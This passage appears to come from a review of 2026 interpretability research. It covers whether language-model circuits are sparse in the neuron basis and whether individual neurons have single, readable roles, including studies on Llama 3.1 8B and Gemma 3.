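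They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one, training the sparse model together with layers that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar intervention had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are early results from four-layer models.

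### Small circuits in ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues expected circuits to be much larger in ordinary models than in sparse ones, and on their tasks they were. But circuits in ordinary language models may look more tangled than they are, partly because researchers measured the wrong numbers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output, which consists of weighted sums of the neurons' activity and, unlike that activity, has no privileged basis.

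The researchers asked which parts of Llama 3.1 8B make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average activity and calculating

(score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing).

A perfect circuit scores 1. Using the neurons instead of the MLP's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, roughly as many as the sparse-autoencoder features needed. The neurons are also part of the model itself, so they have no reconstruction error.

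Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron's strength made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but people chose the 23 neurons, and changing the group for the idea of a state did not change the top answer.

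In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did not choose the tasks in advance. For each of ten million texts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next word, then looked for groups that repeatedly mattered together. They tested each group by removing it and, separately, by removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers except a few that matter for a large share of texts.

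One group makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Its six neurons are in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing the six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means the probabilities stayed the same. Keeping only those six and four of the generally important neurons gave 0.053.

In a closer test on 100 texts, removing any *one* of the six neurons had almost no effect. The strongest neuron could restore most of the behaviour by itself, yet the model hardly changed without it, because others in the group could take over. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

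Groups of at most 128 neurons passed all the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when one group had to account for at least 12 layers. The true shares could be higher, because the method looks only at the last position in the text and may miss groups. But the 10.3% figure uses a lenient criterion, since a text counts even if the group explains the contribution of just one layer.

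Finding small circuits does not by itself establish the separate-units claim. In the toy network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied, every feature had a small circuit, but the circuits shared neurons, so no neuron had a single meaning. The grouping method that Shilov and colleagues used places each neuron in only one group at a time, so it is poorly suited to revealing such sharing.

Several researchers now make the stronger claim that most neurons have one main role. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, and that the main causes were problems in the network's design and weak tools for interpreting it. With a better design and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata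 presents the broader conclusion about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John credited with writing a Gospel. The inputs that activate it most would look unrelated, even though it has the same effect on them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

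This answers part of the case against reading single neurons, but only by changing what "one meaning" refers to. A neuron that promotes "John" for several reasons can have a clear output and still be a poor detector of any one of those reasons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be distributed across readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that what single neurons add can steer a model about as well as trained methods can. However, neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

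The number of neurons an interpreter would have to read also matters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Its sparsity figures come from a single model, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised that model's loss by 2.9%.

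With the same allowance for lost accuracy, inneratom-ai tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the *number* needed rose about twentyfold. These tests kept the active neurons' exact strengths, so they do not support treating neurons as on or off. Even if the individual neurons are readable, a neuron-by-neuron account of a large model may therefore involve far more graded values for a single token than a person could follow.
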